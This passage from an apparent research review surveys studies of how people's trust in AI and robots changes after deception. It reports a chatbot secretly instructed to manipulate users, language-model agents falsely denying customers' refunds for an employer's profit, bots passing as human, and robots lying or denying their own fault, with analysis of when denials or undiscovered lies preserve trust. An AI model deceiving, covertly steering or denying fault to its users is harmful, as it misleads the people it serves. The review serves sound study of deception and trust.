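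People's opinion of a system can change without any change in its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result, measuring influence by asking people whether they had been in the right in a personal conflict and whether they intended to make amends. The notices in Smith and colleagues' experiment may have worked better because they explained the manipulation reply by reply. But they combined tags, explanations and a running summary, so the experiment cannot show which part helped.

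Smith and colleagues asked people about their plans but did not observe whether they followed the advice. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so they could not show distrust by leaving early.

In the group with notices, 40.5% of people's messages showed no resistance. People disputed the content of the model's advice in 28.4% of messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%. However, these figures cover whole conversations of about eight messages, including those sent before the first notice appeared, so some of the cooperation came from people who did not yet know about the manipulation.

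### Learning the truth afterwards

After these ratings, the researchers told both groups that the model had instructions to manipulate them, and what its hidden aim was. Participants then rated the advice again:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without notices, before and after | With notices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
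| It was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| It could help | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

Both groups lowered their opinion of the advice. The group that had seen no notices changed its ratings of accuracy, balance and bias more, as one would expect from people hearing about the manipulation for the first time. They more often wrote that the hidden aim was news to them, while people who had seen notices more often wrote that it confirmed a suspicion.

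Even after learning the truth, the group without notices rated the advice more favourably on all five questions than the group with notices had before the debriefing.

Users may therefore lose less trust in a system if they learn of its deception afterwards than if they learn of it as it happens. People who had already moved 15 points towards the model's view may have found its advice sounder because they now agreed with it. They had also rated the advice a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. Or the notices may have been more convincing because they pointed to particular phrases, while the debriefing described the manipulation only in general terms. If the first explanation is right, a user who reads in the news that an assistant has been steering them for months might still believe much of what it told them.

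### Trust in AI generally

Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, once before the conversation and once after the debriefing:

| AI assistants in general | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 (not significant) | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
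| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Perceived honesty fell the most, by about half a point in each group. Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent reduced trust in AI generally, with or without notices.

The study cannot show that talking to a manipulative model caused participants to lower their ratings, because all of them talked to one and read the debriefing before answering the general questions a second time. People who had talked to an honest assistant might have lowered their ratings just as much after reading that someone can secretly instruct a chatbot to manipulate its users.

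Other results suggest that the debriefing caused much of the effect. Before it, the group without notices rated the model above the middle of the scale for its intentions, reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics, so the manipulation had not turned them against that model, let alone against AI in general. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which was instructed to shift their judgements. It succeeded, and the shift was larger two weeks later. But the participants did not notice the attempt, and rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. This is further evidence that people do not hold a deception against a system when they are unaware of it, although liking a chatbot is not the same as trusting it.

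The notices had some effect of their own. Both groups interacted with the same model and read the same debriefing, but only the group with notices became significantly less confident that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind.

To separate the effect of exposure from that of the debriefing, the researchers would need to add a group that talks to an honest assistant, and ask everyone how much they trust AI in general both before and after the debriefing. If trust fell before the debriefing only among people who had used the manipulative model, the fall would be an effect of exposure. Some users of the honest assistant should also see false notices of deception, because a warning may reduce trust even without deception, as it did in the study of vehicle displays.

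### What a real detector would miss

False notices would be common in practice, because a detector for ordinary chatbots would have to work from the text alone. In the experiment, the notices drew on the tactic and aim that the model chose before writing each reply.

Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them and a language model each labelled the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 for the language model compared with the researchers.

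A detector this poor would flag many harmless replies, which could reduce people's trust in honest assistants. It would also miss many manipulative replies, and the absence of a warning might reassure users who were being deceived. The 78% figure therefore applies to accurate notices, and notices based on existing detectors would probably achieve much less.

### How people react to a hidden aim

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people react to dark patterns, design features that steer users against their own interests. When participants recognised one in a chatbot's replies, many felt distrust or anger, and several described a sense of "being lied to". A smaller group accepted the chatbot's behaviour, and some found polite flattery or comforting agreement normal or even helpful.

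Reactions were milder in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), which asked people about an imaginary AI that reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen respondents had mixed feelings, six considered this good behaviour and six bad. Five of those with mixed feelings thought the user should have known better. Nobody treated it as a matter of loyalty, although the researchers had written the story as a case of betrayal. People who already expect a company's AI to serve the company may have little trust to lose when they learn it does. The respondents were also judging a story about someone else, and some gave the AI credit for admitting what it had done.

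In experiments by Shen and colleagues, some manipulative models had a hidden aim that was good for the user, such as encouraging rest or support from friends. The researchers asked about the model's intentions before they revealed its aim, and afterwards asked only whether the aim was morally wrong. If participants had also rated their trust again after the aim was revealed, the researchers could have seen whether people object to any secret steering or only to steering that harms them. Levine and Schweitzer's experiments with generous liars suggest that the aim would matter a great deal, at least to whether people thought the model meant well.

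### Machines that pass as people

A machine can also deceive people about what it is. People who discover this learn that they have been dealing with a machine and that someone has misled them, and either fact could reduce their trust.

*AI-washing* (2025) helps separate the effect of the lie from dislike of AI, although it concerns companies that hide their use of AI, not machines that pose as people. It measured how betrayed 401 people felt by a firm that either used AI or did not, and that either told the truth about it or lied. The average was 5.51 for a firm that used AI and denied it, 5.06 for one that used AI openly, and 4.37 for one that truthfully said it used none. Dislike of AI could therefore account for 0.69 points of the 1.14-point gap between the first firm and the last, which leaves 0.45 for the lie.

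Economic games provide much more evidence about the first fact than the second. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reported on 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. Half of the participants played with a person and half with a bot that learned as it played. Before the game, the researchers truthfully told about half of each group whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite of the truth.

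People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, and the gap lasted all 50 rounds. The bot won more cooperation than real people did, but only while it passed as human. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. Cooperation did not improve in a further group of 190 people who learned beforehand that players do better if they treat the bot like a human.

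These players' cooperation depended on whether they believed their partner was a person or a bot. When the labels were false, players who thought a person was a bot cooperated less, and those who thought a bot was a person cooperated more. Neither group knew it had been misled, so the players were not punishing deception.

The games mentioned earlier, in which people cooperated less with an AI partner, come from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT made decisions for a real person, who kept the earnings. In a trust game, 74% of players trusted a human decision-maker and 62% trusted ChatGPT. A person received the money in both cases, so the gap cannot simply reflect a reluctance to give money to a machine.

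Some of the 2,905 players did not know whether they were dealing with a person or with ChatGPT. These players used ChatGPT for 41% of their own decisions and expected others to use it too, yet they treated their partners much like people, so suspicion alone did not seem to make them less cooperative. Dvorak and colleagues combined behaviour in five games into an index of how much players' choices contributed to earnings. The index was 0.69 towards a known human, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. If players had assumed a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT and adjusted in proportion, the index for unknown partners would have been about 0.67.

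These experiments show the negative effects of disclosing that a partner is a machine, but they do not test what happens when people discover a deception. No participant started with a false belief, learned the truth, and then decided again how to treat the same partner. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, players either knew the truth before they chose or knew that they might be facing an AI. Hiding bots to avoid these effects would be sensible for a company only if users never found out, or did not much mind when they did.

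### Finding out midway

Users might well find out that they were deceived. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University, argues in Scientific American that people should have the option to learn afterwards whether they dealt with a bot. An experiment to measure how that would affect their trust would have to reveal the bot partway through a game and let people keep playing. The romance-scam study came close to this, but it revealed the AI only after measuring trust and reliance.

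A suitable experiment could have everyone play 50 rounds with the same bot and vary only what they know:

| Group | What players believe in rounds 1 to 25 | What they learn before round 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Their partner is a bot | Nothing new |
| Unsure | Their partner could be a bot or a person | It is a bot |
| Deceived | Their partner is a person | It is a bot |

The informed group would show how people treat a bot when nobody has misled them. If the deceived players fell only to the level of the unsure players after round 25, they would be reacting to the news that their partner was a machine. Any further drop would be due to the deception.

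Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison would be fair. Unsure players treated their partners much like people, so the two groups should cooperate and earn about the same amount in the first half. In Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, the players who heard lies also lost more money, and this comparison would avoid that problem.

The bot would have to make the false claim itself, perhaps by answering "yes" when a player asks whether it is human. If the researchers supplied the label, as in the 2019 experiment, players might blame them instead of the bot.

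## Perceived intention, humanlike design and differences between users

How much trust people lose in a machine after catching it in a lie probably depends on why they think it lied, how humanlike it seems, how much they trusted it before, and who they are. Researchers have studied all of these factors, but seldom with machines that lie. In most experiments, the machine made honest errors or choices that put the user at risk, and some measured only how much people trust a machine before anything goes wrong.

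### A mistake or a choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, varied the reason for a bad outcome while keeping the outcome the same. They sent 44 students on two simulated military scouting missions, where each student followed a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. Both were on-screen characters that an experimenter controlled.

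On each mission, the partner steered safely around one explosive but later led the student towards another, which went off a few metres ahead. On one mission, it explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points:

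| Rating and explanation | After the early success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed an error, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels, and its ability rating partly recovered. When it explained a choice, its ability rating again partly recovered, but its integrity rating hardly changed and its benevolence rating fell further. After the same explosion, students rated the partner's benevolence 1.1 points lower if they thought the partner had knowingly taken the risk.

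The wording may account for some of this gap. The error explanation began with "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology, while the choice explanation admitted no failure.

The partner did not lie in either case. It was open about its choice, which it made for the mission, not for itself. A partner caught lying would probably lose more integrity than this one did, because it would have broken the rule that words should match actions.

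The experiment also suggests how much a partner can gain from an undiscovered lie. The students could not inspect the sensor, so a partner that had knowingly taken the risky route could have blamed the sensor and received a benevolence rating of about 3.8 instead of 2.7. Some students did blame the sensor rather than the partner for the failure, even when the sensor was part of the robot. The corrupt-file story shifts blame in much the same way.

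The effect on reliance is less certain. Students liked the partner less after it explained a choice than after it explained an error, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly (2.5 after a choice, 3.0 after an error). With 44 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a similar gap between opinion and intended behaviour.

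Students reacted to the soldier and the robot in the same way. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. But with only 22 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The two partners were also not very different, as the students rated the soldier's human likeness at only 2.7 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.2.

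### Falsehoods that seem innocent

A bad motive can reduce trust further only if people suspect one, and with language models they often don't. Jones and colleagues' participants, for example, could not tell an adviser's lies from its errors. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, 28 people read about a chatbot that offered increasingly fantastical holiday suggestions. Fifteen called this bad behaviour, nine had mixed feelings and four thought it was good. Only seven used language that implied deceit, such as "lying" or "making up". Participants much more often described the falsehoods as errors by a system that predicts likely text and does not check facts.

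If Kox and colleagues' result carries over, a lie that people mistake for an error should do little lasting harm to their belief in a machine's honesty and goodwill, though they may still think the machine less capable.

People can also recognise a deception and see that it is harmless. The ice cream robot's tricks were plainly a joke, yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment they lowered ratings of the robot's ethics, transparency, benevolence and reliability, with by far the largest effect on reliability. The experiment had no robot that played mean tricks for comparison, so it cannot show how much the friendly motive helped, only that it did not prevent a loss of moral trust.

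*When AI Deceives* (2026) found something similar in reviews of role-playing games, where deceit can be part of the fun. Reviews were worse when players noticed the deception even slightly, and best for versions with a lot of unnoticed deception. The study compared existing versions of games, which may have differed in other ways, and a review measures enjoyment more than trust.

In Levine and Schweitzer's experiments with people, a kind motive protected trust in the liar's goodwill but not in the liar's word.

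### Gestures and suspicion

A machine that behaves like a person may seem more capable of acting intentionally. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested this with 50 men and the humanoid robot Pepper. The robot spoke the same lines to all of them, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half and stayed still with the rest.

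Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that each man had three sessions with the robot. In every session they chatted for four minutes, and then the man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his mind to match its suggestion. The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, the robot interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

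Trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and its influence on decisions fell by more than half. Some of the lost influence may be unrelated to trust, because the robot's arguments had also become worse. Someone who ignores a nonsensical argument for a survival item might still accept a good one.

It is less clear that the expressive robot lost more trust after errors. According to the paper's abstract, expressiveness can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". But in their own summary for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) say that errors damaged both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive.

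The two versions differed more clearly in the brain and hormone responses that accompanied the loss of trust. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps people notice broken norms and one that helps them work out what others intend. Men whose two regions worked together more closely had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, and men with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and were less influenced by it. None of these links appeared with the motionless robot. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that gestures make people see a mistake as a social violation rather than a malfunction.

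That is plausible, but the links are correlations from an exploratory analysis of about 25 young men. Activity in a brain region that people use to read intentions does not show that these men thought the robot meant to be rude. The robot also made errors rather than lying. The closest result involving false statements comes from Nico, the rock-paper-scissors robot, whose false claims looked like cheating when it changed its hand gesture. But changing the gesture was part of how Nico cheated, whereas Pepper's gestures were only part of its manner.

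### A friendly manner and friendly aims

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that making a chatbot more humanlike did not earn it extra trust. Designers often assume that it does, and such trust could reduce the effect of a later failure. The researchers had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with versions of the same language model about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, a human icon, an informal style and varying response times, and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

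People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. But in an investment game afterwards, they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions. The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. People also did not think the humanlike version was more competent or intelligent.

The instructions described the AI as trying to maximise its own points, which may have cancelled out any goodwill from the conversation. The researchers also took care that the chatbot did not deceive anyone, so the experiment concerns people's initial trust, not how much they lose after a lie.

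Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, changed what people believed about the other player's aims. They had 400 US residents play one round of a trust game with either "a human" or "an AI agent". A short description called the other player a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who "wants what's best for them". Out of 10 tokens, people sent on average:

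| Description of the other player | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what's best for them | 4.85 | 3.47 |

People trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human. Selfish aims reduced trust in the AI by 2.85 tokens out of 10, and trust in the human by 1.46. The difference between these reductions is only just statistically significant, and all 10 tokens were worth ten pence.

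This study also involved no lie, and the player described as selfish had not yet done anything. But discovering a self-serving lie is one way to learn that a machine is not acting in your interest. If people react to that discovery as they did to the description, an AI system would lose more trust than a person would. Kox and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, since their robot lost no more trust than the soldier did. However, their partner put the mission first, so its motive differed from that of Samson and Zaleskiewicz's selfish player.

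These experiments suggest that people care more about whose interests a machine serves than about how friendly it sounds. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found that neither a warm tone nor replies tailored to the user significantly changed trust. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reports that people trusted robots least when the robots made errors, and that politeness did not compensate for those errors.

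### When humanlikeness protects trust

Humanlike design could still help after a failure. Kox and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trust fell more steeply after failures by machinelike agents than by humanlike ones, perhaps because people expect machines to be flawless and humans to make mistakes. Other studies they cite found no difference in people's initial expectations. If the earlier experiments and Topoglu and colleagues are both right, humanlike design makes users more forgiving of an error but also more likely to suspect something worse than an error.

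Which effect is larger depends on how many users suspect a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain assistant makes a false statement and loses 1 point of trust with users who think it was an error and 3 points with users who think it was a lie. If 10% think it was a lie, the average loss is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

A humanlike assistant loses only 0.7 points for an apparent error but the same 3 points for an apparent lie. If a share p of users suspect a lie, its average loss is

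0.7(1 − p) + 3p = 0.7 + 2.3p

This is less than 1.2 when p is below about 22%. If the humanlike design raises suspicion from 10% to 15%, it still protects trust, with an average loss of 1.05. If it raises suspicion to 40%, the average loss is 1.62 and the plain assistant loses less trust.

Humanlikeness should therefore protect trust when a failure has an obvious innocent cause, such as a misheard word. It is more likely to reduce trust when the false statement benefits the machine or its owner, as a cover story does, because users can then see a motive for it. No experiment described here has tested this by having a humanlike machine and a plain one tell the same lie.

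### Trust before the lie

People who trust a machine are less likely to check what it tells them, but they may also lose more trust if they discover that it deceived them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) explored this with simulated customers. Eighteen language models played customer-service agents whose employer would profit by denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to, so that ignorance could not explain a false denial.

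The customer was also a language model, with a trust score between 0 and 1 that started at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 and changed after each case. With the 11 agents that lied most readily without being told to, customers who started with low trust caught 72% of the lies, and those who started with high trust caught 32%. The high-trust customers also lost more trust by the end.

Both results largely follow from rules that the researchers wrote. They instructed customers with more trust to check less. They also set the loss after a detected lie at

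0.10 + 0.45t

where t is the customer's current trust. A customer at 0.85 therefore loses 0.48, and one at 0.20 loses 0.19. A customer who starts at 0.20 also cannot lose more than 0.20 in total, because the score cannot fall below zero. The researchers tried a fixed loss of 0.30 as well and got the same general pattern, but the floor at zero would help to produce it under either rule. They say themselves that the results are not estimates of how human trust changes.

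The simulation still shows what its assumptions imply. At the starting values, ignoring the small changes after undetected lies, the average loss of trust per lie is about 0.32 × 0.48 = 0.15 for trusting customers and 0.72 × 0.19 = 0.14 for wary ones. If people behaved like this, trusting users would have fewer but larger losses than wary users, and prior trust would barely affect the average damage from a lie.

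Experiments with people support the first assumption better than the second. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people believed an adviser's later falsehood more readily when the adviser had a good record. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) also found that people who already trusted AI highly were among the most susceptible to misleading explanations. Neither study measured whether trusting people lose more trust than others after discovering a lie.

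### Timing and stakes

Fan and colleagues' experiment did involve deception, because some explanations were designed to make wrong answers look right. More than 200 people gave these explanations almost the same trust ratings as honest explanations of correct answers. Their trust in each task depended mainly on that task's explanation, and little carried over from the previous task. However, trust gradually fell when people repeatedly noticed misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of honest ones. General trust in AI was about the same on average before and after the study, though a sizeable minority trusted AI less afterwards.

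One discovered lie among many separate tasks may therefore do little damage, while a series of lies does more. But distrust sometimes carries over even to a new partner. Students in Kox and colleagues' study rated their partner on the second mission about a quarter of a point lower than on the first, even though the researchers had stressed that it was a new partner. This may be because the students had just walked into an explosion, which is more memorable than a bad explanation. They may also have been getting tired or learning what to expect from the task.

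There is even less evidence on stakes. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which people trusted an AI assistant more than a human one when the risk was high, and both equally when it was low. This result concerns trust before a failure. High stakes could make people rely more on a machine they think is capable but also abandon it sooner after a lie, because the same loss of trust is more likely to leave their trust below the level of risk they perceive. In Fan and colleagues' study, people were most easily misled on harder tasks and on factual subjects such as medicine, where mistakes can be serious and are hard for a layperson to spot.

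### Knowledge of AI and thinking style

In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who said they knew more about AI relied more on an assistant's advice but trusted its competence less. The researchers suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have followed it strategically without thinking highly of it, but they tested neither explanation. The finding is a correlation, and people who say they know a lot about AI may just be confident.

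Studies that train users give better evidence about cause and effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people act out the stages of a language model's training. Afterwards, participants rated their knowledge of AI higher and were harder for an AI to persuade. Their trust in AI did not change, and neither trust nor self-rated knowledge explained why they were harder to persuade. Teaching people how a model works may protect them from being misled without making them more distrustful.

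Warnings may affect trust most among people who know little about AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using AI for health questions brought the trust of people with little knowledge of AI closer to that of people with more. It also left people who dislike analytical thinking less confident about when to trust an answer. These were two of the three significant results from ten tests, and the one for trust (p = 0.033) could fairly easily be due to chance. The study tested warnings about mistakes and did not examine how people respond to discovering a lie.

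Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting their advisers' arguments, and Fan and colleagues found that younger and less formally educated people were more easily misled. Both findings are associations, and they are much more useful for predicting who will believe a lie than who will stop trusting its source.

### Past deception and culture

People who have been deceived before might be quicker to distrust a machine. Zhang, Jing and Gu (*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, 2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States whether anyone had ever deceived them and how much it had affected them. In China, people with more experience of deception had slightly less trust in AI without a body, such as chatbots. Their trust was 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra point on the deception scale. The US sample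 showed no significant link.

This is a weak correlation, and the questions were about being deceived in life, not by AI. Generally suspicious people may both remember more deceptions and trust chatbots less. A result that is significant in one country but not the other also doesn't show that the two countries differ.

The Chinese results suggested an indirect link between experience of deception and trust in robots and other AI with a body. People with more experience of deception tended to be less trusting in general, and less trusting people trusted these machines less. The American results showed no such pattern, but the American answers to the four questions about general trust were so inconsistent with one another (a reliability of 0.26, where researchers usually want at least 0.7) that a real link could have gone unnoticed.

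Culture may also influence how people respond to humanlike design. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, a more humanlike chatbot increased Brazilians' self-reported trust, while a version with humanlike design but a factual tone reduced it among Japanese participants. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. About 100 people in each country used each version, and the researchers treat these differences as exploratory.

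Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that Korean participants were more likely than Americans to assume that a robot's flaws would persist, which lowered their trust in both its competence and its integrity. People who expect a machine's faults to last might also expect a machine that has lied once to lie again, but the flaws in this finding were in performance, and the idea has not yet been tested with a lie.

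## Apology, denial and explanation after a lie

After a lie, a machine can apologise, explain why it lied, deny that it did, or offer compensation. Researchers call these responses trust repair. Most of their experiments involve robots that made honest mistakes, so there is little direct evidence about what a machine should say after deceiving someone.

### A false warning about police

The main exception is *Lying About Lying* (2023), by Rogers, Webber and Howard. In a driving simulation, participants had to rush a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the car's robot assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. There were no police. On arrival, participants learned that the warning had been false, and the robot gave one of five replies:

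| The robot's reply | Did it admit the deception? |
|---|---|
| No apology, only a message that they had arrived | No |
| A bare "I'm sorry" | No |
| An apology for deceiving them | Yes |
| An emotional apology for deceiving them, with a plea for forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology that explained the deception: it had feared they would drive recklessly while upset | Yes |

The lie influenced many of them. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the 20 people who took part in person obeyed the robot, as did 31% of the 341 who took part online. Those who obeyed in person tended to say that the robot knew more about the situation than they did. In a comparison without a robot, only 11% kept to the limit. (The review says that 11% exceeded it, but this must be a slip, because the warning would then have made people drive faster.)

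Trust fell after all five replies, so none of them fully repaired it. In the online experiment, trust fell significantly less after the bare "I'm sorry" than after the other four. (The review's text says trust ended up lowest after this reply, but its table refers to the change in trust, and a smaller change means a smaller loss.) The in-person experiment had only about four people per reply, far too few to compare the replies.

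The most informative comparison is between participants who heard a bare apology and those who heard a plain apology for deceiving them. Both groups had heard the same false warning, and the main difference was whether the robot said it had deceived them. Those who heard the admission trusted the robot less. This is some of the most direct evidence that people mind a machine's lie more than a false statement they can take for an error. The comparison may understate how much more they mind it, because an admission can also win some trust, as in Tabatabaei and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

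Rogers and colleagues found the success of the bare apology worrying. People tend to assume that false information from a robot is a malfunction, and an apology that doesn't mention the deception exploits that assumption. The researchers concluded that people realise a robot has deceived them only if someone explicitly tells them.

Among participants who did hear an admission, the reply that explained the lie worked best. But this robot had a fairly good excuse, since it said it had lied to keep the driver safe. An assistant that blamed a file to hide its own crash would have no such excuse. In Kox and colleagues' military simulation, participants rated a partner as less benevolent after it explained that it had knowingly taken a risk to save time. An explanation probably helps only if it gives a motive that the listener can accept.

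The experiment doesn't show whether people rely on a robot less after such a lie. The researchers recorded speeding before participants knew the warning was false, and participants never had to decide whether to obey a second warning. More than two-thirds of the online participants had also ignored the first warning, so the lie had done them no harm.

### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, gave people a chance to retaliate against a robot that had let them down. Their 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Both players shot asteroids for points. Occasionally, one of them received a power-up and could either destroy every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds.

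Before round 3, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it immobilised them during the round anyway. With half the participants, it immediately exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like incompetence. With the rest, it cheered "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button.

Participants received their own power-up in the next round, and again in rounds 6 and 9. Destroying the asteroids earned them about 90 points on average, and immobilising Echo only about 58, so people who chose to immobilise it usually gave up points to do so. After the game, they rated their trust in Echo and how far they agreed that it had lied to them, both on seven-point scales. The published averages imply the two figures marked "about":

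| What Echo said | Immobilised Echo at the first chance | Trust | "Echo lied to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a mistake, then apologised | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Claimed a mistake, then denied it | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Cheered, then apologised | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Cheered, then denied it | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The robot that cheered and then denied everything (last row) provoked by far the most retaliation, but its trust rating was no worse than average. Each group had only 20 or 21 people, so 60% means 12 people, though the gap between this group and the first is still clear.

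Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated in anger but gave their ratings after they had calmed down. By then, participants had also seen Echo receive another power-up in round 8 and not use it against them, which may have improved their opinion. At the second and third chances to immobilise Echo, people who had heard it cheer were no longer significantly more likely to do so than those who had heard it claim a mistake.

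Across all participants, those who retaliated by immobilising Echo at the first chance trusted it less than those who didn't (2.70 against 3.27). But the correlation between retaliation and trust ratings was only −0.29, so they shared about 8% of their variation and neither is a good guide to the other. Retaliation doesn't measure reliance either, because participants could spare Echo without depending on anything it said. Most participants said that strategy had influenced their choices, and many of those who immobilised Echo at the first chance mentioned revenge. One wrote that they wanted to get Echo back for lying.

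Twenty participants agreed afterwards that they had promised not to immobilise Echo. Of these, 90% never immobilised it, compared with 52% of the others. Being lied to may free people from a norm of trusting the liar, but most of these players kept their promise even though Echo had broken its own first. They also trusted Echo more than the others did, but people who readily make promises to a robot may be trusting by nature.

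### Why a denial can be a second lie

Echo's denial was false, so it added a lie to a broken promise. It also contradicted what Echo had said a minute earlier. Echo had told half of the people who heard the denial that it hit the wrong button, and it had celebrated in front of the other half.

Participants who heard Echo cheer and then apologise were surer that it had lied (6.50) than those who heard it cheer and then deny it (5.05), so they did not clearly treat the denial as another lie. The apology explicitly admitted breaking the promise ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did"), whereas the denial may have made some participants wonder whether the tablet was at fault. As in the driving experiment, the robot's admission seems to have been the strongest evidence that it had lied.

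In a study of trust between people, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues had participants act as hiring managers and watch a job interview with an accountant who had filed a false tax return. When the accountant seemed not to have known the rules, participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial. When the false filing seemed deliberate, they trusted the accountant more after a denial. Admitting incompetence does fairly little damage to trust, because people forgive one mistake by someone who is usually competent. Admitting dishonesty confirms that the person was dishonest, while a denial leaves some doubt.

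The trust ratings in Sebo and colleagues' experiment follow the same pattern. After an apparent mistake, the apology scored higher than the denial, and the difference is statistically clear. After the cheering, the denial scored slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, compared apology, denial and compensation after robots committed either competence or integrity violations. Competence violations mainly reduced trust in the robot's performance, while integrity violations mainly reduced moral trust. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did after both kinds of violation. People with a trusting disposition responded better to apologies.

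The discomfort after integrity violations suggests that a denial can have drawbacks even where Kim and colleagues' theory favours it. Similarly, participants in Sebo and colleagues' study rated Echo's warmth at 4.67 out of 9 after a denial and 5.50 after an apology. A denial may therefore protect a robot's reputation for honesty but still make the robot less pleasant to deal with, which could matter if people are free to stop using it.

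Denial looks more effective when people can't easily check it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treated a person's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low and estimated how often that level changed after each event. After a failed delivery, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, but 0.74 if it gave a long explanation. Once trust was low, the long explanation was the reply most likely to restore it, with a probability of 0.10. The paper advises against a denial that deceives people or shifts blame when the robot is at fault.

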